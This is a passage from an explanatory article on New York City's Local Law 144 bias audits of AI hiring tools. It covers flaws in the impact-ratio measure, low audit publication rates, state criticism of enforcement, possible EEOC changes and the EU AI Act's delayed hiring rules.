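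The auditing company Holistic AI warned the city about a related weakness before the city adopted the rule. In a comment listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the company said that the measure could give misleading results when scores have two separate peaks. For instance, if a group's members score either very high or just below the median, the measure would make the group seem to do worse than it actually does near the top.

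Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the rule's example seems to merge all positions into one calculation. Doing this with the pymetrics data would produce a ratio of about 0.90 for Black applicants and hide the 82 positions with adverse impact.

The rule sets no minimum ratio. Its culture-fit example includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on 12 people, and the rule would not stop the employer from using the tool.

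### Where the law stands

Local Law 144 remains in force, and the rule took effect on July 5, 2023. Galdón-Clavell reports that *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, found published audits for only 5% of 391 employers, and that 96% of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers without a published audit haven't necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. But those with poor results have an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't, so the 96% figure can't be taken as typical of hiring tools.

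The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner. Stricter enforcement would lead to more audits, but it would not improve the way rankings are measured.

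The EEOC may soon rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, the federal guidelines behind the 0.8 figure. National Law Review reports that the agency planned to do so in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the plan to the White House for review. It doesn't appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

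New York City takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a report on workforce composition that larger employers file with the federal government. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish that report. This makes the categories less secure than the city's formula, which should survive because it is written into the city's own rule. As Seyfarth explains, the proposal changes nothing until the agency considers public comments and issues a final rule.

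The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It requires risk management, human oversight and continued monitoring after a system goes into use. These requirements were to apply from August 2, 2026, but Galdón-Clavell reports that an agreement in May postponed them to December 2, 2027. Neither EU nor Spanish law sets a numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule.
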